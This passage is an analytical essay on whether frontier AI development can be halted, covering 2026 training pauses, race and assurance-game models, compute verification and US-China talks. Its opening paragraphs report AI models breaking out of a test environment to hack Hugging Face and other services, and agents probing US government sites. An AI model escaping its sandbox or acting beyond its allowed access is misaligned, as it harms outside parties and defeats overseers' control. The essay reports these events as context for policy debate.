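In July OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, remained on hold after that, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Anthropic had similar trouble with its models and disclosed around the start of September that it had paused training unreleased models for several weeks.

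OpenAI announced another pause in late September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly while searching US government websites. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) dates this pause from 20 September to 1 October. The latest step is Anthropic's six-week training delay, which Amodei announced on 30 November together with the 14-day wait before using new models for AI research.

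These pauses are strong evidence against one version of the inevitability claim, which is that a leading AI company could not survive stopping for a few weeks. Two of them did so in the same summer. Investors did not seem to mind much either. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 percent in early trading after the November announcement. However, that is only one morning's trading, and the delay was short enough that shareholders may have expected it to cost them very little.

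They would have been right, given that Lifland's group expects the training delay to gain two to three days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same group's model of AI progress and find that a waiting period on new models would gain more time. They calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and that the 60-day wait Amodei wants in law would delay it by 126. The gain is limited because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two, but 126 days is about a third of a year.

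A company that pauses its own work also decides when to resume it. At Asilomar, scientists from many laboratories publicly agreed on the conditions for resuming work. Each of the AI companies decided on its own to pause after an accident, and then decided for itself that its new safeguards were good enough. Former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

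Only governments could require that of everyone, and in the same week as OpenAI's September announcement, US president Donald Trump said he would not. He had just agreed with Xi Jinping to share information about the dangers of AI. He then told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot and he meant to keep it that way, but he did not say that brakes wouldn't work.

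## Would rivals carry on? Testing the argument from competition

A rival was Trump's reason for refusing to slow down, and Amodei's case in January also centred on rivals. Their argument deserves a careful test because it doesn't depend on anyone being greedy or reckless, and it can persuade even people who wish nobody were building AI.

The most advanced AI has great commercial and military value. Several companies and at least two countries can develop it using widely known methods, and none of them can check whether the others have stopped. Each therefore has to assume that if it stopped, somebody else would carry on. If only the careful developers stopped, the technology would still arrive, but someone else would lead, probably whoever worries least about the danger.

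The argument depends on each premise. If only one country could build frontier AI, it could stop the work alone. If inspectors could confirm who had stopped, each side could stop on the condition that the other did too. And if a lead were worth less than people think, fewer countries would break an agreement to get one.

### How competition selects technologies

The political scientist Allan Dafoe has explained why the pattern might be general. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), he asks how technology can seem to have a direction of its own when people make all the decisions. His answer, which he calls military–economic adaptationism, resembles natural selection. Societies adopt different technologies, some of which make them richer or stronger. The stronger societies expand or attract imitators, while those that refuse these technologies fall behind until they are absorbed or adopt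 the technologies too. Eventually most remaining societies use the competitive technologies, whether or not their members wanted them.

Japan is a familiar example. After American warships forced it to open its ports in 1854, it replaced the samurai with a conscript army and built railways, steelworks and a modern navy within about fifty years. China and Korea moved more slowly and lost territory or independence.

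Dafoe says this theory works best for large groups over long periods when competition is fierce, and he accepts that people have much more freedom in smaller decisions over shorter times. Competition takes time to eliminate those who fall behind. So the theory is good evidence that a country could not do without modern weapons for a century, but poor evidence about whether two governments could put off some training runs for two years. The main question is how much time competition would need in the case of AI. If a lead of a few months can grow by itself, because the leader's AI builds better AI, then two years might be as decisive as fifty were in the nineteenth century.

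Selection also favours technologies that help their owners. A superintelligence that its builder cannot control might not be one of them.

### A game with two players

A small game shows how much depends on the value of a lead. Two governments, A and B, each decide whether to restrain their AI developers or to race. The payoffs are invented, and A's comes first in each pair.

| | B restrains | B races |
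|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both do best if both restrain. But A does not know what B will do, so let p be the chance that B restrains. If A restrains, its expected payoff is 4p. If A races, its expected payoff is 3p + 2(1 − p), which is 2 + p. Restraint is the better choice when 4p is greater than 2 + p, which means p is above two thirds.

If the lone racer's payoff rises from 3 to 5, A's expected payoff from racing becomes 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p it expects from restraint for every value of p. A should therefore race even if A is certain that B will restrain. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by restraining.

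Game theorists call the first version an assurance game or stag hunt, and the second a prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, the claim that "our rivals would carry on" follows from what the rivals want, but in the assurance game it is a guess about what they expect, and they would stop if they were confident enough that everybody else would. Someone who relies on the competition argument should therefore explain why winning alone is better than a world in which everyone holds back. Showing that being left behind is terrible is not enough, because in the first game A should still restrain if it is sufficiently confident that B will. If the payoff for restraining alone fell from 0 to −10, A would need to be about 92 percent sure.

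Checking can turn one game into the other. If the lone racer's payoff is again 5, suppose each side has a probability d of catching the other cheating early enough to start racing itself and bring both payoffs to 2. A lone racer can then expect 5 − 3d, and a side that restrains while the other cheats can expect 2d. With an even chance of detection, restraint is again the better choice when p is above two thirds. If d is 80 percent, p only has to be above 22 percent. Inspectors can therefore be useful even if they miss some cheating, as long as they catch the rest early enough for the other side to respond.

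More rivals make restraint harder to justify. Suppose A faces four rivals and restraint is worthwhile only if all four join in. If each is 90 percent likely to do so, independently of the others, the chance that all four will is about 66 percent, just short of the two thirds needed in the first game.

### Models of a race

The best-known formal model is *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman first published in 2013. Several teams compete to build a transformative AI. Each has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works safely with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster for everybody. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is the enmity between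 teams.

To illustrate the result, suppose two teams know each other's capabilities. One leads by Δ and chooses safety level s. The other can overtake only by choosing a safety level just under s − Δ, which gives it an expected score of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected score is s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is worthwhile when s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader chooses a safety level no higher than that. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses s = 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity is only 0.25, the leader can choose s = 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20 percent.

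Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that extra teams and more hostility between them can both increase the danger. Information can too, because teams that learn they are close cut back on safety. Inspections could therefore add to the danger by revealing how close rivals are. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager found in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) that rivals who learn they are close compete harder, while those who learn they are far apart can relax, and that which effect is larger depends on the race.

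The model cannot show that races are unavoidable, although it is often used to argue this, because no team in it can choose not to build and one team always wins. It also leaves out governments, treaties and inspectors. It does show how dangerous a race could be if one took place, and the smaller the lead, the stronger the reason it gives for trying to avoid one.

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman start from two assumptions that supporters of a race to superintelligence usually make: superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states are rational and understand this. They argue that these assumptions make racing foolish for a state. A rival that expected to lose everything would have a reason to attack before the race was over. Hurrying would increase the chance that the winner lost control of its own system. If the winner did keep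 control, such concentrated power would threaten democracy at home. They conclude that the game is a "trust dilemma", another name for the assurance game, and that cooperation is both better and achievable.

The payoff table shows roughly how much risk their conclusion requires. Suppose a lone racer gets 5 if all goes well and 0 if it loses control of its AI or starts a war. With a 40 percent chance of disaster, its expected payoff is 3, as in the first game. If the chance is above 20 percent, the expected payoff is less than the 4 it would get from mutual restraint, so racing against a partner who restrains is a mistake. If the chance is below 20 percent, the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

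So the argument works only on people who think the danger is large. A president who put the chance of disaster at 2 percent could accept all of Katzke and Futerman's reasoning and still race. The argument also offers little reassurance if only one side is worried. And someone who sees AI as an ordinary, very profitable industry would reject the argument's assumption about military advantage, and might prefer everyone racing to everyone holding back. That person would carry on even if every rival had stopped, so for them competition isn't the real obstacle to a halt.

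Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggest in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states might restrain one another without a treaty. If one country tried to build superintelligence, the others could sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by striking its data centres. A country that raced alone would then never receive its payoff of 5. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation replied in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that such threats could make the rivalry less stable. *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* (2025), by Alex Amadori and colleagues, also lists among the likely results of a race a pre-emptive war started by the country that is falling behind.

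All of this work assumes that both sides are trying to build superintelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the evidence for a Chinese race towards it was weak. Even if the evidence has become stronger since, anyone who says "China will never stop" ought to show what China is doing to build superintelligence.

### What inspectors could see

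The claim that nobody can verify a halt is too strong. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few factories can make. A government that controlled those factories or their suppliers could register each chip and track where it went.

Nobody does this reliably today. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024. Their middle estimate was 140,000, enough for one of the largest computing clusters of the time. Export controls failed to stop those chips, but these controls rely mostly on sellers' paperwork, and a treaty could require stricter registration. Chips already in circulation would still be a problem for several years.

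Large data centres are much harder to hide than crates of chips, because satellites can photograph their substations and cooling plants. Epoch AI, a research group with no powers of inspection, tracks the biggest sites from satellite images, building permits and public statements. But a photograph cannot show whether the chips inside are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. The two uses have also become harder to tell apart, because modern training involves a model attempting millions of tasks, which looks a lot like ordinary use.

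Inspectors need some access to chips to find out what they are being used for. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on. Inspectors would choose chips at random, and the developer would have to produce a training record that matched the snapshots. Inspectors could check relatively few chips this way. If 1 percent of registered chips took part in a forbidden run, a random check of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. The method would not cover unregistered chips.

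The most detailed recent study is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues. They looked at rules for work that uses thousands of high-end chips, and concluded that states could eventually check compliance in six largely independent ways. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through programmes for whistleblowers. A cheat would have to defeat all six at once. However, some of the technology does not yet exist or has not been seriously tested, and Baker and colleagues say it needs significant progress before states could rely on it.

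The word "eventually" supports a company's claim that nobody could verify a halt this winter, but not a claim that nobody ever could. The methods that rely on people may also be more promising than they were in 2025. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* work where a secret training run would have to take place, and many would presumably report a violation. There is no comparable list of Chinese employees, and a whistleblower in China would take a much greater risk.

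### What inspectors would miss

Better algorithms let developers get the same results from fewer chips. A researcher can think of one without using a data centre, and inspectors cannot detect this. A treaty that limited only chips would therefore slow AI down without stopping it.

Epoch AI estimated that, in the years before the recent acceleration, the computing power behind the largest models grew by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, while better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about 3 a year. As a rough guide, if progress depends on the two multiplied together, freezing computing power at its current level would slow progress to about 42 percent of its former speed. After ten years, the delay would be nearly six years.

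The delay is probably smaller now that AI is speeding up the development of its successors. If algorithms improved by a factor of 30 each year, progress would continue at about 70 percent of its speed during a freeze on computing power, so a ten-year freeze would delay it by only about three years. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a strict limit would therefore slow improvements to algorithms too. Still, it is a good reason to doubt any proposal that would only count chips.

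Developers can also split a training run between many smaller sites. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, on computers spread over three continents. The model was tiny by frontier standards, and connecting distant sites wastes some of their capacity. A government trying to hide a frontier run would still need about as many chips as it would at a single site, but it could put them in buildings that attract no attention.

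Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt, tried to deal with both problems in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. These limits fit together fairly well, because 16 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Anyone cheating would therefore have to link many small clusters and keep them all secret. The draft also restricts research on better algorithms, which follows from the problem but would mean policing what scientists study and publish. Many people who would accept inspections of data centres would object to that.

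Verification is possible for large training runs in known places, harder for hidden or scattered runs, and weak for ideas. A two-year halt depends mainly on verifying large runs in known places. A fifty-year halt would also depend on verifying hidden or scattered runs and ideas, because by then a dangerous run might need very few chips.

### How far behind is China?

The competition argument also holds only if a rival could take the lead. In *What Huawei's Horinger Data Center Reveals About China's Compute Gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Chinese companies have plenty of energy, but Huawei's chips are less efficient than Nvidia's, and it makes far fewer of them.

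Two sites may not be representative of their countries. An older Epoch study, from the spring of 2025, found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it identified, and China had 15 percent. The study covered only a small part of the world's total, and Chinese owners may have had reasons not to disclose their supercomputers. But both estimates suggest a wide gap.

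American officials agree. After the Shenzhen meeting in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get with a licence, and that few were ordering it because China was developing its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He thought the Chinese were "probably many years behind". That week the Commerce Department had also acted against Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in data centres abroad.

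In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The two statements are compatible, but they support different policies. The further behind China is, the more time the United States has to be careful. A speaker who stresses China's weakness when defending export controls and its strength when opposing a slowdown should say which they believe.

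The gap in finished models is much narrower than the gap in chips. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, partly because followers can learn from what leaders publish and from the answers the leaders' models give. If American companies stopped, Chinese developers would lose that help and might need considerably longer than seven months to catch up, though nobody knows how much longer.

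### What the two governments did in 2026

When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, both governments treated it as a trick. Trump dismissed fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to give China the advantage, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media accused Amodei of "fearmongering" to give America the advantage, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Each side suspected that restraint would help the other, as one would expect in an assurance game with little trust. But a government that only wanted to win would have had the same reason to object, so the accusations don't show which game the two countries are playing.

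Within weeks, during Xi's state visit to Washington in late September, the two countries set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com quotes both official announcements, which are almost identical. The White House text refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, where the Chinese text refers to AI. Both governments promised another exchange, the White House "by November" and the Chinese State Council in November.

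Neither announcement commits anyone to slow down. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what the two sides would tell each other. Those details were still missing in mid-November. Bessent wanted each side to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its models, but EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

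At a dinner in New York on 11 November, Bessent said he wanted the two countries to use the Shenzhen talks to build the channel and also to exchange their standards for testing large models, the Chinese news site Phoenix reported in *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). Shared tests would help prepare for an agreement, since two governments can hardly limit dangerous models without a common way of recognising them.

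Bessent announced afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This limits how armies use AI, but not how powerful the AI may become. A week later, neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

The two presidents disagreed in public about wider rules. Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for the technology to stay under human control, as Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Seven weeks earlier, soon after the Washington summit, The Star had already reported a similar refusal by Trump in *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

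This fits badly with Amodei's January argument that the democracies might stop but the authoritarian states could not be persuaded to. In the autumn of 2026 the clearest public refusal came from the American president. Xi's call for cooperation and human control doesn't show that China is ready for a halt. It commits him to very little, and a country that is behind has an obvious interest in rules that restrain the one ahead. But the evidence doesn't show that China would refuse either, because nobody has made it a serious offer. Until someone does, the claim that China would never agree is an untested prediction, and a Chinese official could make the same claim about Washington.

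At home, Trump chose a voluntary agreement. At the end of September, he and six companies signed a White House accord on super intelligence that provides for internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia took part in the meeting. The accord is not legally binding (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), although the White House was considering giving it legal force (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

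The accord is about how carefully companies work. For anyone who wants a slowdown, the outside audits are its most useful part, because an auditor who already knows a company's training plans could also confirm that it had kept to an agreed speed. Amodei makes the same point about the evaluators he wants inside each company, and calls their presence the key step in verifying promises about pace. Neither the accord nor the incident channel provides the international effort on pacing tools that the employees had requested in July.

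### One company, one country or everyone

This year's pauses showed that one company can halt for a few weeks. Halting for a year or more would be much harder on revenue and staff, but nothing physical or legal prevents it. The argument from competition is strongest against this kind of halt, by one company alone. If Anthropic stopped for two years, its customers could go to OpenAI or Google, and frontier AI would probably arrive at nearly the same time as it would have otherwise. A company that says "if we stopped, others would carry on" is almost certainly right about the next few years.

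Companies could do more by stopping together, but competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and would need government support. A legislature could remove this legal obstacle.

A halt by one country is also feasible, at least for the United States. There are only a few leading American companies, their data centres are easy to find, and Congress could pass a law that applied to all of them. The difficulty is that rivals abroad could carry on. Suppose China is seven months behind and moves at half its usual speed because of chip controls and the lack of new American models to learn from. It would need about 14 months to reach the point where the Americans had stopped. On those assumptions, the United States could halt for six months and still be ahead,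 but it would lose its lead if it halted for two years. The assumed speed is a guess, and at full speed China would catch up in seven months.

So the claim that no country can safely stop alone is false for short halts and plausible for long ones. A company that uses this claim to oppose a bill should say how long the bill's halt would last and how large it thinks the American lead is.

A halt by everyone would need the agreement of relatively few governments. The United States and China have most of the computing power, and a small group of other places, including Taiwan and the Netherlands, make the best chips or the machines that produce them. If these governments agreed to a halt, they could probably detect a large violation over the next few years, especially if they funded the research that Baker and colleagues describe. They would have much less chance of enforcing a halt for decades.

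The agreement itself is missing. While Trump opposes global rules, a worldwide halt is not going to happen, and a company can fairly say so. But his term ends in January 2029, so anyone who says that no coalition could halt AI in the next ten years is also predicting what his successors and the Chinese government will do. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reported that analysts saw AI as a shared risk for the two countries, with competition still looming. That leaves open whether the leaders would prefer to win alone or to stop together. If they would rather stop together, each still needs to believe that the other probably will, and much of their evidence is what companies and governments say in public.

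## When saying it helps to make it true

When a company or government says in public that its rivals will never stop, the rivals hear it too and may change what they do. The sociologist Robert Merton (1948) named this effect in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, which describes a false belief that leads people to behave in a way that makes it true. In his invented example, set in 1932, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail. Depositors rush to take out their money, and because no bank can repay everyone at once, it collapses within two days. Whoever started the rumour can then cite the collapse as proof. Merton also describes two nations that believe war between them is "inevitable". Each arms itself against the other's defences, and the weapons help to bring the war about.

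The philosophers Owen King and Mayli Mertens later gave a more exact account in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* (2023). On their account, a prediction fulfils itself when people find it credible enough to act on, and their actions produce the predicted outcome. People may find it credible because of the predictor's reputation, or because everyone else is relying on it, even if the evidence is poor.

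King and Mertens also drop Merton's condition that the belief must start out false. A careless bonfire can cause a forest fire even if lightning would soon have started one anyway. Likewise, a prediction can bring about an outcome that would have happened without it, so a claim that a technology is inevitable can be both self-fulfilling and correct.

### What one announcement can do

In the first payoff table for two governments, restraint was the better choice only if the other side had more than a two-thirds chance of restraining. Suppose each government puts that chance at 70 percent. Restraint is then worth 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 and racing is worth 2 + 0.7 = 2.7, so both hold back and each gets 4. Then a respected executive announces that nobody can stop AI, and both governments lower their estimate to 60 percent. Restraint is now worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so both race and each gets 2. The result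 appears to confirm the executive's prediction.

The announcement changed the governments' decision only because they were close to the threshold. A ten-point drop makes a difference only to a government that starts between about 67 and 77 percent. A government that starts at 90 percent falls to 80 and still holds back, while one that starts at 50 percent is already racing.

The statement must also be fairly informative to justify a drop of ten points. Under Bayes' rule, which determines how much evidence should change a belief, the executive would have to be about one and a half times as likely to make the announcement if the other side was going to race as if it was going to restrain itself. An executive who would say the same thing in either case has provided no evidence, so a careful listener should stay at 70 percent.

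But each government also knows that the other heard the announcement. If A thinks B may have believed the announcement, A has a reason to expect B to race, even if A itself gave it no weight. Merton's depositors had the same problem. A depositor who knows the rumour is false should still join the queue if she expects her neighbours to believe it.

### Rivals

The American arms build-up of the early 1960s is a partial example. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union then expanded its own force. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who oversaw the build-up, said in 1967 that the country would not have built so large an arsenal if it had known more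 about Soviet plans. Rivalry between the armed services and other pressures also contributed.

Most of the evidence about AI concerns talk of a race with China, the reason people usually give for saying that nobody can stop. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) treated this talk as a possible danger separate from that of a real race. They were concerned that developers might cut corners on safety and that the risk of conflict might grow, but they did not measure whether either had happened.

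Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (May 2026) reports that China's main AI plan focuses on spreading applications through the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It also describes a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, held just after the White House had published a plan whose first line declared a race for "global dominance in AI". A Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. That is the mechanism Merton described, but the evidence is only one person's remark, which an American researcher passed on.

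In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) still judged in October 2026 that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence, and urged the United States not to provoke it. If they are right, American statements that China will never stop could help to start the race that those statements describe, though there is little evidence so far that such statements have had this effect.

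### Investors

Saying that a technology is inevitable gives people a reason to invest in it, because if somebody is going to build it, investors only have to work out who will profit. The extra money pays for chips, power stations and staff, which bring the technology closer. Fisher and Severini noticed a similar pressure on developers, who compete harder to be first once they believe that AI will transform society.

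Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a 2024 essay that the United States needed a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy to beat China. According to Transformer, he then launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. His essay may have helped to attract that money, but AI companies' revenues were also growing quickly, which investors would have noticed without the essay.

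Such pitches can also fail. Transformer recounts a report that in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One of the officials later concluded it was just a sales pitch.

Moore's law is the best-known case of a forecast that an industry turned into a target. From the 1990s, chipmakers and their suppliers published joint roadmaps of what each part of the industry had to deliver, and when. A company that made lithography machines could invest in the next generation because it expected chipmakers to be ready for it, and chipmakers invested because they expected their rivals to. Sociologists of expectations, who study how promises about a technology organise the work of building it, often discuss this example. But a shared expectation can still fail. The industry also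 expected processor clock speeds to keep rising, and they stalled in the mid-2000s because faster chips ran too hot.

### Legislators

A legislator who thinks nobody can stop AI has little reason to draft a law to stop it or to fund research on verification. If enough of her colleagues agree, in five years there will be no such law and no tested way to inspect a data centre. Stopping AI will then be harder than it was when she decided it was impossible, and the next legislator will have better grounds for giving up.

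Companies have often used competition with China to argue against regulation. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* dates the practice to the mid-2010s. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes "self-fulfilling cycles" in which talk of competition justifies the behaviour that makes countries insecure. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". Advertisements for a moratorium on state AI laws, quoted in a Lawfare article, used the same argument.

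The argument has had mixed success. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but the main reason he gave was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, so legislators can evidently hear a lot about the race with China and still refuse what the industry asks for.

### People who might have objected

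Psychologists have tested whether people come to like what they expect to happen. *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) reports a survey of 288 people at an airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University in the week before the 2000 US presidential election. Each person read an invented expert forecast, which ranged from a clear win for Al Gore to a clear win for George W. Bush, and then rated how desirable each presidency would be. Republicans and Democrats both tended to rate a candidate higher when the forecast favoured him, even if he was the other party's candidate, though the rise in Democrats' ratings of Bush fell just short of statistical significance. The ratings of people who supported neither party did not shift with the forecast.

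In their other experiment, 203 Stanford students read that a change in tuition fees was 20, 50 or 80 percent likely. When the change was large, they rated it more favourably the more likely it was, whether fees were going up or down. When it was small, the likelihood made no difference to their ratings. People seem to adjust their preferences only when they care about the outcome.

But people can resist a restriction that is only likely. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) describe an experiment with 76 students. Some read that their government had decided to lower speed limits in cities and that the law would definitely come into effect. Others read that the law still needed a vote, which it would probably pass. Compared with a control group, students who thought the law was certain supported it more, and those who thought it was only likely supported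 it less. Both effects came mainly from frequent drivers. In a second experiment, 258 Americans read about a ban on using a phone while driving. The same pattern appeared when the ban applied to the United States, but not when it applied to India.

These results seem to conflict with those of the tuition experiment, where students came to view a fee increase more favourably even though it was only 80 percent likely. Perhaps people defend a freedom more stubbornly than their money. But if the 2012 result holds for AI, "inevitable" and "very likely" could have opposite effects on the public. A company that honestly wrote "probably" might provoke opposition it would have avoided by claiming certainty.

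In *Inaugurating Rationalization*, Laurin (2018) looked for the effect outside the laboratory and found that it grew when a change came into force. San Franciscans viewed a ban on selling plastic water bottles more favourably just after it began than just before. After Ontario banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, smokers recalled having smoked less in those places than they had reported before the ban. Americans, including those who had preferred another candidate, rated Donald Trump's presidency more favourably in the three days after his first inauguration than before it.

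The San Francisco result is weak evidence because it rests on samples of 29 people before the ban and 50 after it, according to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*. The other two studies are more convincing because they followed the same people over time. In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, Laurin concludes that polls taken before a policy starts will overestimate the opposition it eventually meets.

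None of these experiments was about AI, and most concerned events with a known date or a clear official source. People who hear that AI is inevitable can also hear Lifland and others deny it, so the claim may not feel certain enough to make them accept the outcome. Laurin's field studies suggest that people adjust more to AI products they already use than to predictions about superintelligence.

### When the claim is true, or backfires

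None of this shows that claims of inevitability are false. If a rival has already decided to race, a speaker who says so has not caused the race. Keeping quiet can also do harm. Suppose a government believes there is a 70 percent chance that its rival will show restraint, when the true chance is 30 percent. The government will choose restraint, but at the true odds restraint is worth 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 and racing is worth 2.3. An official who knew the true figure and said nothing, for fear of encouraging a race, would have left the government worse off.

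A prediction can also help to make itself false. Kennedy's warning about nuclear weapons probably did this by helping to build support for the treaty that limited their spread. Saying that dangerous AI is unstoppable may likewise frighten people into trying to stop it.

A single speaker probably has little effect in most cases, because governments have intelligence agencies, investors can read accounts, and many other people are making similar claims. The effect is likely to be largest when the speaker is well placed to know, the listeners are close to changing their minds, and other evidence is scarce. An executive who tells an undecided legislator what rival laboratories will do may meet all three conditions.

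### Predicting and deciding

A smoker may sensibly predict from the statistics that she will probably fail to quit. But this prediction is a poor reason to light the next cigarette, because she is still deciding whether to light it. A company that gives its prediction that frontier AI will arrive soon as a reason for building it may be making the same mistake, since the prediction includes the company's own plans.

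King and Mertens call it a process mistake to treat something as an outside fact when your own activity influences it. They imagine a police department whose software has a bug that makes it predict crime hotspots at random. One captain sends extra patrols to the predicted places. The patrols record more crime there, so the captain sees no sign of the bug and concludes that the software works. Another captain keeps patrols at their usual level everywhere, sees that the predictions are wrong, and looks for the fault.

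The same thing could happen with AI. If everyone believes that a halt is impossible, nobody will attempt one, and the lack of one will seem to confirm the belief. A company that forecasts more capable models and then builds them will also look like a good forecaster. It may deserve that reputation for predicting its models, but not for predicting what governments could agree to.

It can be hard to hold anyone responsible for the result of a self-fulfilling prediction. King and Mertens point out that the person who made the prediction can say she was only predicting, while the person who acted on it can say he took the outcome as given. An executive and a legislator could give those answers about a law that neither of them attempted.

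Separate forecasts for different courses of action would help. Suppose a company thinks there is a 90 percent chance that somebody will build superintelligence by 2030 if it carries on, 85 percent if it stops alone, and 30 percent if all the leading developers stop under an enforced agreement. "It will happen whatever we do" is then nearly right about the company acting alone, but badly wrong as an argument against the agreement, which would reduce the chance by 60 percentage points. Each of its rivals could publish the same figures and honestly say that its own withdrawal would make little difference. But each would be treating the others' conduct as fixed, when it could help to change that conduct by joining the agreement.

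A speaker with power over the outcome should therefore say how much of the forecast depends on outside facts, such as the price of chips or the intentions of the Chinese government, and how much depends on the speaker's own choices. The same applies to lawmakers such as Blumenthal, who was predicting a decision he could vote on when he dismissed a pause.

The payoff table also implies that if a credible promise to stop when others stop raised each government's estimate from 60 to 70 percent, both would switch from racing to restraint. Such a promise is harder to make credible than a threat to carry on, because everyone can already see the data centres. But a speaker who refuses to make that promise should at least present the refusal as a decision, as Trump did in September.

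## From "it will happen anyway" to "so we may build it"

Even if thieves are certain to rob a bank tonight, a passer-by may not rob it first. In the same way, a company that proved that somebody will build powerful AI would not yet have shown that it may build it too. The forecast is about what other people will do, and the company needs a further argument about its own conduct. That argument usually runs like this:

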